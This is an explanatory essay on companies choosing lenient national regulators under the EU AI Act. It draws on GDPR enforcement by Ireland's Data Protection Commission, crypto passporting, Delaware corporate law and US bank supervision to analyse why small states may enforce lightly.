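# Jurisdiction shopping under the EU AI Act and the role of small states

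## What does it mean for a company to choose its regulator?

Jurisdiction shopping means arranging a business so that a preferred national authority oversees it, when several authorities apply the same or similar rules. The practice has a long history in the European Union because the single market lets a company settle in one member state and sell in all the others. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has revived the subject. It has been in force since August 2024 and sets the same rules for all 27 member states, but national authorities do much of the enforcement, so an AI company could in principle settle where it expects the most lenient treatment.

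A company's choice of regulator may matter even though the EU AI Act sets the same rules for every member state, because national authorities have to apply them. Harmonised rules are meant to make companies indifferent to whether, say, Estonia or Portugal supervises them. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS (2025) counts those authorities and another 208 national bodies that protect fundamental rights, all of which will have to interpret the Act.

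EU law mostly lets national authorities decide which complaints deserve months of work and which get a form letter. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an authority may decline a cross-border case "because of a formal policy of prioritisation", according to *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023), issued by the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities sit together. The GDPR as adopted also required the authority leading a case to send its counterparts a draft decision "without delay", but set no number of days. The AI Act caps fines, but member states write the rules on penalties, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures as long as the penalties are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments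 that took effect in July, left member states that latitude.

Authorities also differ over how to interpret the law's wording in a particular case. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of web tracking, classes Germany and Spain as countries of high enforcement. It describes a German case in which Lower Saxony's data protection authority pursued a web publisher over its cookie banner, and a court in Hannover agreed that offering "Accept all", "Accept & close x" and "Settings" did not produce valid consent. A publisher with the same banner would not face such action from an authority that never looks at banners.

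Crypto regulation is a newer example. In September 2025 the financial supervisors of France, Italy and Austria complained of "major differences" in how national authorities were applying the EU's crypto law, MiCA, in its first months, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-France threatens to block crypto licence 'passporting' in EU regulatory fight* (2025). The three gave no examples. They also wanted supervision of the largest firms to move to ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, which is based in Paris and for which France has long sought more power, so their complaint is weak evidence on its own. However, ESMA's reviewers found that Malta's regulator had not done enough to assess the risks before licensing one crypto company, which they did not name. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites the GDPR as a precedent for national approaches drifting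 apart, and identifies the same risk in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, the supervised programmes in which a firm develops and tests an AI system before sale.

### Who is in charge

Whether a company can exploit these differences depends on how the law picks the authority. Under home-state control, the state where a firm has its seat or its licence supervises what it does across the EU. For example, a broker with an Irish licence answers to the Irish supervisor for the advice it sends to a client in Lisbon. Under host-state control, each state supervises what people sell or use on its own territory, so an inspector in Lyon can take an unsafe cheese off the shelf whether the dairy is in Normandy or in Belgium. A company's choice of address therefore matters a lot under home-state control but hardly at all under host-state control.

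Home-state control usually comes with a passport, the right of a firm authorised in one member state to serve the whole single market without a second licence. The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) gives investment firms this right, and MiCA gives it to crypto firms. By September 2025 the American exchange Coinbase held a licence from Luxembourg and its rival Gemini held one from Malta, each valid in all 27 member states.

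Under the GDPR's version, the one-stop shop, the authority in the state where a company has its main establishment leads on its cross-border cases. The EDPB gives the example of a food retailer with its headquarters in Rotterdam and shops in several countries. If managers in Rotterdam make all the decisions about using customers' data for marketing, the Dutch authority takes the lead, even when the customer who complains lives elsewhere. The other countries' authorities still have a say, so home-state control is weaker here than under a broker's passport.

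Product safety law, on which the AI Act builds, relies on two other kinds of body. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, distinguishes them by when they act. A market surveillance authority checks products already on the market, and can demand documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. It can, for example, order a shop to stop selling a phone charger that catches fire. A notified body checks products before sale. It might examine a new pacemaker and issue the certificate that lets the manufacturer sell it anywhere in the EU. Member states designate notified bodies, which must be independent of the companies they assess.

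Few of the people doing market surveillance under the AI Act will be new to regulation. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of 14 national plans, found that governments mostly relied on existing institutions. Nine countries, including Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg, gave enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026).

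### Three kinds of weak authority

"Weak" covers several conditions that look alike from outside, because each produces a short list of fines.

An authority can be lenient by policy, even when it has the staff and powers to be strict. Such an authority closes cases early, sets fines far below the legal maximum, and sees the firms it supervises as an industry to look after. Small states may have economic reasons to favor this approach.

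Another authority may want to act but lack the means, and it would be odd to call that leniency. Member states had to name their AI authorities by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin notes that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered eight of the 27 countries. Having a national law is not always enough. Denmark was one of only three countries that Cullen International found to have a national AI law in April 2026. Yet when new rules on chatbots and manipulated images began to apply that August, the country still had no national supervisor for them, and Danes had no domestic route for complaints, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

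Some authorities have the means and the will to enforce the Act but take years to do it. They must consult their counterparts in cross-border cases, and a company with good lawyers can contest each step. Some of the delay comes from fair procedure. Even the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models and certain systems, must now send a company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file before deciding that one of those systems breaks the rules. The Office must also request a judge's permission for an inspection where national law requires it.

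Distinguishing a lenient authority from an under-resourced or slow one takes evidence from inside the authority. The signs of leniency are warnings in cases with solid proof, fines that stay low after the budget has grown, and harsher results from other authorities on the same facts. The signs of a lack of resources are few staff per supervised firm, missing legislation, and unopened complaints. If the number of cases rises when funding does, lack of resources was the problem. A slow authority's records show long gaps between dated steps, but its eventual decisions can be severe.

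Deliberate leniency and limited capacity overlap. A government that wants light supervision can underfund the authority instead of ordering it to be lenient, and an authority that expects a decade in court may settle for less than the case deserves. A low headcount therefore does not rule out deliberate leniency. It helps to know whether the authority asked for more money and who refused.

Whether an authority is understaffed, stuck in procedure or lenient by policy matters mostly for choosing a remedy. Money helps an authority without staff, and deadlines help one stuck in procedure. Neither does much about leniency by policy, and correcting that requires somebody outside the country with the power to step in. The company may not care about the reason, because it benefits equally from five undisturbed years of business under a friendly supervisor or an overloaded one.

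### Shopping, and merely ending up somewhere

A company shops for a regulator only if it moves or structures itself in order to get that regulator, so being under a weak authority is not enough. For example, a software firm might have opened its European headquarters in 2008 in a state with a low corporate tax, then come under that state's data protection authority when the GDPR took effect ten years later. Its customers in other countries may be badly protected as a result, but the firm did not choose the state for its data protection authority.

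EU law comes closest to defining this in its rules for investment firms. Under a recital of the 2014 directive (a passage that explains a law's aims but is not binding on its own), supervisors should refuse or withdraw a licence where the facts clearly indicate that a firm chose a state "for the purpose of evading the stricter standards" of another state in which it does most of its business. The relevant facts include the firm's business plan, the geographical spread of its activities and what it actually does. The test is sensible, but the authority that has to apply it is the one the firm chose.

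Under the GDPR, a company's lead regulator depends on where the company makes its decisions about personal data, whatever its motive for locating there. The EDPB wrote in its guidelines that the GDPR "does not permit 'forum shopping'". If a company claims a main establishment where no real decisions about personal data take place, the authorities can examine the evidence and choose the lead themselves, and the company bears the burden of proof. According to JD Supra's summary of a February 2024 opinion, the EDPB confirmed that a company's central administration counts as its main establishment only if the company decides there how and why to process personal data, and can have those decisions carried out.

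This rules out an office that exists in name only, but not a company that really moves its decision-makers, whatever its reasons. In another of the EDPB's examples, a bank runs its banking from Frankfurt but lets its Vienna office decide everything about insurance data, so a German authority leads on the first and the Austrian authority on the second. A company could adopt the same structure in order to choose its regulators and stay within the rules. A company with no European base must deal with the authority of every member state in which it is active, which is reason enough to open an office in one of them, and it can choose which.

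A company's motive for choosing a regulator is hard to prove from outside, so the useful evidence is circumstantial. It includes whether the company arrived before or after the authority became responsible for firms like it, whether its staff and decision-making moved to the country where it is registered, and how many of its customers live there. A company that leaves once its supervisor becomes stricter also reveals a lot about its motive. Accusations without such detail deserve some caution. Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, who heads France's financial markets authority, told Reuters that crypto platforms were "doing their regulatory shopping all over Europe" in search of a weak link, but she named none of them.

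Jurisdiction shopping, as the term is used here, means choosing among authorities inside the EU, all of which apply the AI Act. Leaving the EU is a different strategy. The Act also applies to providers outside the Union if they sell into it or if people in the Union use what their systems produce, and some legal scholars read this as an attempt to close off regulatory arbitrage. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that opportunities for such arbitrage remain.

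### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act sorts AI systems by how dangerous their use is. It bans some practices outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices, since the July 2026 amendments added systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

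High-risk systems are legal but subject to the strictest requirements, such as technical documentation, quality standards for training data, and monitoring after sale. Some are standalone systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers' creditworthiness. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

Transparency duties apply more widely. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, deepfakes need a label, and generated content must carry a machine-readable mark. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop that must put up a notice because its cameras read customers' faces to choose advertisements for them. Most other systems face few obligations or none.

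General-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products, have separate rules, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risks. Only the Commission enforces these rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most AI systems, with exceptions that the amendments widened.

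| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| The original eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (enforceable since 2 August 2026) |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks from systems already on sale) |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
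| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates are the result of a postponement. Legislators explained in the preamble to the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their governance and assessment systems. The delay is therefore partly due to the second kind of weakness, the lack of means. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in late November that the Commission was still working towards December 2027 and was consulting on a template for the impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from then. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

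The AI Act duties most likely to make a company care which national authority supervises it do not yet apply to anyone, so there is no enforcement record to compare. This makes it hard to find AI companies that have already shopped for a regulator. The nearest evidence comes from fields where one small state has already supervised firms serving the whole continent: data protection in Ireland, online gambling in Malta and retail investment in Cyprus.

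## Why might a small state supervise a large industry lightly?

When a firm sells across the whole EU but is supervised by its home state, that state collects the firm's taxes and licence fees, and its residents get most of the jobs. If the firm harms its customers, though, nearly all the victims live and vote in other countries. The smaller the home state, the greater this imbalance. Its supervisor may therefore have little reason to be strict, even if nobody in its government is corrupt or has ever considered these incentives.

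### The home state's side

Suppose a service causes €100 million of harm a year, spread evenly over the EU's population, and earns its home state €2 million in revenue. The EU had 452 million inhabitants in January 2026, according to the Eurostat figures in Thomas's *Where in the EU is the population growing the most?* (2026). Malta had about 0.6 million, as Vreme's *EU ima 16 miliona više stanovnika nego pre 20 godina* (2026) reported from the same release, or 0.13% of the total. If Malta hosted the service, its residents would suffer about €0.13 million of the harm, and the state would earn fifteen times that. Germany, with 18.5% of the population, would suffer €18.5 million of harm for the same revenue. The revenue would exceed the harm to residents in any state with less than 2% of the EU's population, or about 9 million people. The EU as a whole would have a net loss of €98 million wherever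 the firm settled.

The revenue also means more to a small state. Two million euros is over €3 for each inhabitant of Malta and about two cents for each inhabitant of Germany. Ravi Kanbur and Michael Keen reached a similar result for taxes in 1993. In their model, the smaller of two neighbouring countries sets the lower tax rate because it gives up little revenue from its few residents and gains a lot from foreigners who cross the border to shop.

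This arithmetic leaves out fines. If the home state keeps the fines it imposes, a single €200 million fine would bring in as much as the state collects from the firm in a hundred years, and a government interested only in revenue would impose it. Leniency then makes financial sense only if a fine would put revenue from other firms at risk. If the state hosts a hundred such firms and a harsh decision would drive them all away, it would lose €200 million a year. The incentive argument is therefore strongest where one industry makes up a large part of a small economy, and weak for a state that hosts only a firm or two.

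Banking offers some evidence that supervisors respond to where the harm falls. A supervisor has less reason to close a failing bank early if many of its depositors and borrowers live abroad, because foreigners bear part of the cost of waiting, as VoxEU's *Cross-border banking and national supervision* explains. Foreign shareholders have the opposite effect, since they would collect part of the gains if the bank recovered. *Supervising cross-border banks* (Beck, Todorov and Wagner, 2013) found that, during the financial crisis, regulators stepped in at a more fragile stage when a bank had many foreign deposits and assets and few foreign owners. Foreign ownership also matters for technology companies, because a state that hosts the European subsidiary of an American firm gets taxes and jobs from it but few of the profits.

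### The firm's side

Suppose that breaking a rule earns a firm €50 million and that the fine is €200 million (again, invented figures). A firm that cares only about money will break the rule if the chance of a fine is below 25%, because a 25% chance of losing €200 million costs €50 million on average. If its one supervisor has a 10% chance of imposing the fine, the firm loses €20 million on average, which leaves an average profit of €30 million. Even an active supervisor could have a chance that low if it noticed half of all breaches, pursued 40% of those and won half of the resulting court cases. With a 10% chance of a fine, only a fine above €500 million would deter the firm.

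Delay also helps the firm. If the €200 million fine falls due after eight years and the firm can earn 8% a year on its money, the fine costs it about €108 million in today's terms. The chance of a fine would then have to be above 46% to deter the firm.

If any of the 27 national authorities could impose the fine, and each independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that none would act is 0.95^27, or about 25%. The chance that at least one would act is therefore about 75%, three times what is needed to deter the firm. Many weak authorities can thus deter a firm better than one that is twice as strong as any of them.

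This result depends on every authority being able to impose the whole fine. If each could punish only the harm in its own country, and the fines added up to €200 million across the EU, the firm would pay €10 million on average, half of what it would pay under the single supervisor.

The result also depends on the authorities acting independently. If 26 of them act only when the home authority does, the chance of a fine falls back to 5%. Deterrence also fails if each authority relies on the others to take the case and its own chance of acting slips from 5% to 1%. The chance that at least one acts is then about 24%, and the breach is profitable again.

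Each authority has good reason to wait for another to investigate. Suppose an investigation costs €1 million and would end the €100 million of harm. The state that pays for it gains only its own residents' share of the benefit, so investigating alone is worthwhile only for states with more than 1% of the EU's population, or about 4.5 million people. Germany's share would be €18.5 million, so it should investigate alone if the law allows it, although it would be better off if France paid instead.

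### The argument over Delaware

American lawyers have argued about competition between small and large jurisdictions since the 1970s, mostly over company law. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. About half of American public companies have chosen Delaware, the second smallest state (Anderson and Manns, *The Delaware Delusion*, 2015). Delaware earns a large income from the annual tax these companies pay.

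William Cary, a former chairman of the US securities regulator, argued in 1974 that the tax income states earn from incorporations corrupted their law. Managers have a large say in where a company incorporates, so a state that wants the tax will write rules that please managers at the shareholders' expense. Cary examined several decisions by Delaware's Supreme Court, found them too favourable to management, and concluded that the states were in a race to the bottom.

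Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that managers also have to compete, for investors' money. If Delaware let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, and managers would then have a reason to prefer a better law. Ahdieh (2012) points out that Winter's reply depends on this competition among managers for capital, which later scholars tended to merge with the competition among states for companies.

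Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, thinks the race-to-the-bottom and race-to-the-top camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Even Lucian Bebchuk, the best-known heir to Cary's race-to-the-bottom view, expects companies to pick a worse law only when the loss in company value is not excessive compared with what managers gain. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, early defenders of the race-to-the-top view, accept that managers regularly choose rules that protect them from takeovers and lower the company's value.

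The evidence is mixed on whether shareholders gain when companies choose their state of incorporation. Share prices rise by around 1% when companies announce that they will reincorporate in another state, but shareholders have to approve these moves, so the worst ones may never happen. Robert Daines found that investors valued Delaware companies more highly than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found that this premium was no longer significant after 1996. Anderson and Manns studied mergers between companies from different states, which in effect move assets from one state's law to another's. Returns were about the same whether the assets moved into Delaware or out of it.

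Most US states hardly compete for companies because, Kahan argues, they charge a low flat tax and would earn little from attracting them. Nevada, an exception, raised its maximum annual tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003 and, according to research that Kahan cites, has attracted some companies that want very lax laws. Small size is perhaps the only factor that he is reasonably confident makes a jurisdiction more likely to compete. He adds that distance and language may hold back some of the smallest EU countries, including Cyprus, though Cyprus still became a home for retail brokers.

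Delaware's legislature loosened its corporate law in March 2025, after several companies had left. Previously, a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder escaped strict review in court only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough for most deals. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere. After the announcement, the Delaware companies' shares did 1.4% worse, a loss of about $700 billion, and companies that give insiders extra voting rights did even worse.

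Two economists from the consultancy Charles River Associates reported no loss to shareholders in *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), but they looked only at the large American companies in the S&P 500, over more than five weeks, and did not adjust for differences between firms. Khoo and Tallarita's study is more careful, though it relies on a short period around one announcement.

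Delaware's Supreme Court has since upheld the law, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21* (2026), but companies are still leaving. Anderson (2026), in *The race for corporate America*, counted 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas by the middle of 2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025, though lawyers told the *Daily Journal* that they saw no mass exodus. Delaware, a small state, relaxed its rules under the threat of departures, as Cary would have predicted. If Khoo and Tallarita are right, investors also valued its companies lower as a result, as Winter would have predicted.

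### When only enforcement varies

Because the AI Act is the same in every member state, a state can offer an AI company only softer enforcement, which weakens Winter's reply in two ways. First, investors can read a Delaware statute and adjust the price they pay for shares, but outsiders cannot see which investigations a regulator chose not to open. Second, weak enforcement can harm people who are not shareholders. Investors can refuse to buy shares, and shareholders can vote on a move to another state, but a job applicant rejected by a badly tested program has no such influence over its maker. The maker's investors may even gain from weak supervision.

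Part of Winter's argument still applies when the customers are businesses. A hospital that buys diagnostic software has its own patients and liabilities to consider, and may pay more for a product whose supervisor it trusts. Moving a company is also harder in the EU than in the United States, where a company can change its state by merging with a subsidiary that exists only on paper. If the choice of supervisor depends on where decisions are made, as under the GDPR, the people who make them have to move too.

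American banking is a better guide to this situation than American company law, because in banking different supervisors enforce the same rules. Banks with a state charter answer to both a state supervisor and a federal one, and a 1994 law made the two take turns examining each bank, every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule was fixed, a bank in trouble could not choose the milder examiner. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two supervisors gave the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who also tended to reverse the downgrades at the next visit. The gap was widest in the rating for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

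Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners became more lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap with federal examiners by about half. State examiners were also more lenient with larger banks. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. Neither corruption nor the hope of a later job in banking explained the gap, and examiners in the lenient states were in fact less likely to move to the financial industry.

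Leniency led to more bank failures in the lenient states, and more banks there could not repay the government aid they had received in the financial crisis. New banks also opened more often in those states, which is consistent with jurisdiction shopping but does not prove it.

One of their findings complicates the invented example of the 27 authorities, in which extra supervisors can only help. State and federal supervisors had both examined these banks in every cycle before they began taking turns. After the change, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks that had no such change. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that sharing the work with a lenient supervisor diluted the strict one's control. A second authority therefore adds little if the strict one steps back as a result.

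### The small state's defence

A small state that depends on an industry has a lot to lose from a scandal in it. Firms want its licences only as long as other countries accept them, and France's threat to refuse crypto firms licensed elsewhere showed how quickly that acceptance can come into question. Legal scholars make a similar argument, which they call credible commitment, that companies trust Delaware to keep its law in good order because the state depends on incorporations.

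Research on tax havens fits this view. Dhammika Dharmapala and James Hines found in 2009 that havens are mostly small, affluent countries, and that well-governed countries are much more likely to become havens than badly governed ones. Investors apparently want low taxes from a government they can trust.

In these examples, the trust of the people who choose the location is what matters. A regulator can be popular with companies because it answers letters quickly and rarely fines anyone, while consumers abroad have never heard of it. Concern for its reputation makes it stricter only if those consumers or their governments can act when that reputation is poor. Delaware faces such a threat from Congress, which can replace state company law with federal law. Harvard law professor Mark Roe argues in *Delaware's Competition* that this threat makes it impossible to tell whether Delaware's law is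 the product of competition or of what Washington will tolerate. Kahan thinks the threat is serious only when a scandal has made reform popular, and that the state has more freedom at other times.

Small states can also be better at supervision. Delaware has a specialist business court that other states have found difficult to copy, even though they could easily copy its statutes. In a 2000 book on small states in the EU, the political scientist Baldur Thorhallsson found that their small administrations concentrate on the few subjects that matter most to them and rely on the Commission for much of the rest. An authority that deals with hundreds of gambling companies will probably recognise their tactics better than one in a large country that deals with five. The American bank study gives this some support, because it found that training and experience went with stricter supervision, whereas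 the number of examiners per bank made no measurable difference. However, Thorhallsson's small administrations choose their subjects for their importance to the national economy, which is also the reason they might supervise the companies lightly.

Companies that cluster in a small state may also have come for its tax rate, language or staff. Even in the United States, where moving is cheap, companies give practical reasons for it. TripAdvisor said it was paying $250,725 a year in Delaware, compared with a $500 licence fee in Nevada, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DExit*, and other companies said they wanted to be where their business already was. Such statements are partly public relations, since few companies would tell their shareholders they were moving to be harder to sue. For start-ups, though, the researchers Kahan cites found that the choice depended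 on which state's law the investors already knew.

Large states also have reasons to be lenient, above all towards companies they regard as national champions. Wirecard, a German payments company, was in the DAX, the country's leading share index. In 2019 BaFin, the German financial supervisor, temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists who had questioned its accounts. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 with €1.9 billion missing from its balance sheet (Commercial Payments International, *ESMA find loopholes in German supervision of Wirecard's financial reporting*). ESMA (2020) reviewed the case within months and found deficiencies in BaFin's market monitoring and in its independence from the government and the companies it oversaw.

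Germany has 18.5% of the EU's population, so it should have acted early on Wirecard if the share of harm at home were all that counted. Pride in a successful company seems to have mattered more, so a country's size is a poor guide to how strictly it will supervise a favoured firm. But a large state does have more of the victims among its own voters. Many of the investors who lost money on Wirecard were German, and Germany was already reviewing its supervision of company accounts when ESMA published its findings. Customers in Lyon or Warsaw have no vote in a small state that licensed the firm they dealt with, so pressure on its supervisor has to come from their own governments or from the EU.

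## What happened when Ireland became the data protection regulator for Big Tech?

Ireland has a little over 1% of the EU's population, but its Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, Microsoft and X across the Union. The DPC issued €4.04 billion in fines between May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, even though a small state that hosts so much of one industry seems to have good reasons to be lenient with it. By February 2026 the DPC had collected less than €20 million of those fines. It imposed about a third of the total only because authorities in other countries overruled it.

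### The path of a case

A woman in Vienna who thinks Instagram has misused her data can complain to the Austrian authority, which forwards the complaint to the DPC and remains her point of contact. About two-thirds of the cross-border complaints on which the DPC leads have reached it this way, and people sent the rest to the DPC directly. The DPC can also open an inquiry on its own initiative.

After investigating, the DPC sends a draft decision to the authorities of the other countries concerned. They have four weeks to raise what the GDPR calls a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the DPC accepts an objection, it amends the draft. Otherwise it has to refer the dispute to the EDPB, whose members normally decide by a two-thirds majority. The EDPB's decision binds the DPC, which then has one month to issue the final decision in its own name. The company can appeal in the Irish courts.

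If a complaint fails, the authority that first received it issues the rejection, so that the complainant can challenge it in their own country's courts. In January 2023, a German authority had to issue the rejection after the DPC rejected part of a complaint about WhatsApp (Data Protection Commission, 2023).

Few complaints get as far as a dispute between authorities. The DPC closed 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 163 of them through a settlement between the company and the complainant. Only six ended in a formal decision. The DPC reprimanded the company in four and found no breach in the other two, so none led to a fine. It received 315 new cross-border complaints that year, and about 400 were still open by December, or two years' work at the 2025 pace.

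### WhatsApp, 2018 to 2026

WhatsApp's case has been through every stage. The Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry on 10 December 2018, according to its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021). It examined whether the company had clearly explained what it did with people's data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. The case also concerned people without a WhatsApp account, because the app processed phone numbers from its users' address books. WhatsApp turned non-users' numbers into shortened codes and kept the codes.

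The DPC sent its draft decision to the other authorities in December 2020. It had found that users received only 59% of the information to which the GDPR entitled them, and that non-users received none. It estimated that this affected about 63% of the population of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) as users, and another 24% as non-users. The DPC called the breaches very serious and suggested a fine of €50 million, according to The Journal's *'Patent ambiguity': WhatsApp's record €225 million fine underlines grave transparency issues* (2021).

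Eight authorities objected. The German authority calculated that the fine came to at most €0.11 per person affected, and warned that other companies would conclude they could disregard the law at little cost. The DPC could not reach agreement with the eight and referred the dispute to the EDPB on 3 June 2021.

The EDPB took less than two months to adopt Binding Decision 1/2021 (*Décision contraignante n° 01/2021*, 2021), which shows how closely it can correct a lead authority's work. WhatsApp had argued that a company's turnover matters only for the legal maximum of a fine. The EDPB replied that turnover can also affect the amount, since a fine that ignores a company's size may not deter it. It told the DPC to count the turnover of the whole Facebook group and to set a fine that reflected all the breaches, not just the most serious one.

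The EDPB also ordered the DPC to find further breaches, including one of the GDPR's general principle of transparency, and to treat the stored codes as personal data. It cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. It required a higher fine but let the DPC set the amount, which was €225 million.

The EDPB did not accept every objection. Italy and Hungary argued that WhatsApp had broken the law deliberately, but the EDPB found no proof of intent. Germany argued that WhatsApp had no legal basis for processing non-users' data, but the EDPB declined to rule because the case file lacked enough evidence. The DPC had compiled the file, so its choice of what to investigate in 2018 limited what 27 countries could decide in 2021.

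WhatsApp then appealed against the fine in Ireland and asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the EDPB's decision. The General Court refused to hear the case in December 2022. It reasoned that the EDPB's decision was only an intermediate step, and that WhatsApp could challenge the DPC's final decision before an Irish judge.

On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned this ruling. It held that the EDPB's decision directly changes WhatsApp's legal position, because the decision settles the EDPB's position for good and leaves national authorities no discretion over the breaches it finds (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). WhatsApp may therefore challenge the EDPB directly. The case went back to the General Court, which must now consider whether WhatsApp broke the law.

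More than seven years after the inquiry began, no court had answered that question. The DPC investigated for two years, the authorities then argued for about eight months, and the courts spent nearly four and a half years on whether WhatsApp could sue the EDPB. If WhatsApp can earn 8% a year on its money and no court adds interest, the time in court alone has cut the real cost of the €225 million fine to about €159 million.

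A company that loses before the EDPB can now bring challenges in two courts, which could lengthen future cases. Irish judges have somewhat reduced the risk of delay. At Meta's request, the Irish High Court had agreed to pause another of the company's appeals until the Luxembourg case brought by WhatsApp, which Meta owns, was over. The Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2025 because Meta had not shown that going ahead would harm it.

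### Four billion euros, mostly unpaid

In February 2026, The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* counted 15 DPC decisions, 11 of them concerning Meta or its subsidiaries. Companies challenged 13 of the 15 in court, where the five largest fines are all being contested. The two uncontested fines were small: Meta paid €17 million over its records of data breaches, and Twitter, now X, paid €450,000 for reporting a breach late.

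| Company | Date | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Transfers of data to the United States |
| TikTok | April 2025 | €530 million | Transfers of data to China |
| Meta (Instagram) | September 2022 | €405 million | Teenagers' contact details, public by default |
| TikTok | 2023 | €345 million | Children's privacy settings |
| LinkedIn | October 2024 | €310 million | Targeted advertising |

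The DPC cannot collect a fine until an Irish court has confirmed it, and the court will not do so while an appeal is pending. In 2025 the DPC imposed over €530 million in fines and collected €125,000. The €125,000 came from a public education body in Dublin, which did not contest its fine.

An appeal can also suspend the orders that accompany a fine. The DPC found that TikTok had let staff in China view European users' data without ensuring it was as well protected there as in the EU. It ordered TikTok to stop the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok told the High Court that the order would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 the court suspended the order until it decides the appeal, on condition that TikTok tells its users more about the transfers and pursues the appeal quickly. The DPC has challenged the suspension in Ireland's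 Supreme Court.

TikTok had also told the inquiry throughout that it kept no European data on servers in China. It discovered in February 2025 that this was wrong and told the DPC in April. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July.

LinkedIn's case began with a French non-profit's complaint in 2018, and the DPC decided it in October 2024. In December 2025 the High Court spent three days on preliminary questions, such as how closely a judge may review a DPC decision and whether a company may bring evidence it never showed the DPC. The answers will affect every other appeal, so Meta tried to join the hearing, but the court refused. Part of the delay in Ireland therefore comes from law that nobody had tested before the first billion-euro cases.

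### Who set the fines

The DPC did not propose the largest fine on the list, €1.2 billion against Meta. It had concluded that Facebook's transfers of European data to the United States were unlawful, and wanted to order Meta to suspend them. Other authorities thought Meta should also be fined for the transfers it had already made. The EDPB then had to decide whether to add a fine and an order to bring the data already transferred into line with the GDPR, according to its *Binding Decision 1/2023* (2023). In April 2023 it instructed the DPC to impose a fine. Its chair, Andrea Jelinek, called the transfers "systematic, repetitive and continuous", as quoted in the EFDPO's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook*. The DPC announced the fine in May and described it as reflecting the EDPB's view, according to PogoWasRight's *Meta fined record $1.3 billion for violating EU privacy rules*.

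The EDPB accounts for nearly €1.4 billion of the €4.04 billion through two cases, including the €175 million increase in WhatsApp's fine.

The DPC's proposal to suspend Meta's data transfers without fining the company was not necessarily lenient. TikTok's evidence in court suggests that a company may fear an order to stop transferring data more than a fine of half a billion euros. But a suspension applies only to future transfers. Meta had been transferring data on the disputed terms since July 2020, and without a fine it would have kept any gains from those transfers.

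More recently the DPC and its counterparts have agreed more often. Its €530 million fine against TikTok caused no dispute among them. In a case about a person's request for their data from Microsoft, one authority objected, the DPC revised its draft, and all the others accepted the new version. Even in January 2023, when relations were poor, no authority objected to the DPC's finding that WhatsApp did not need users' consent to process data for service improvement and security.

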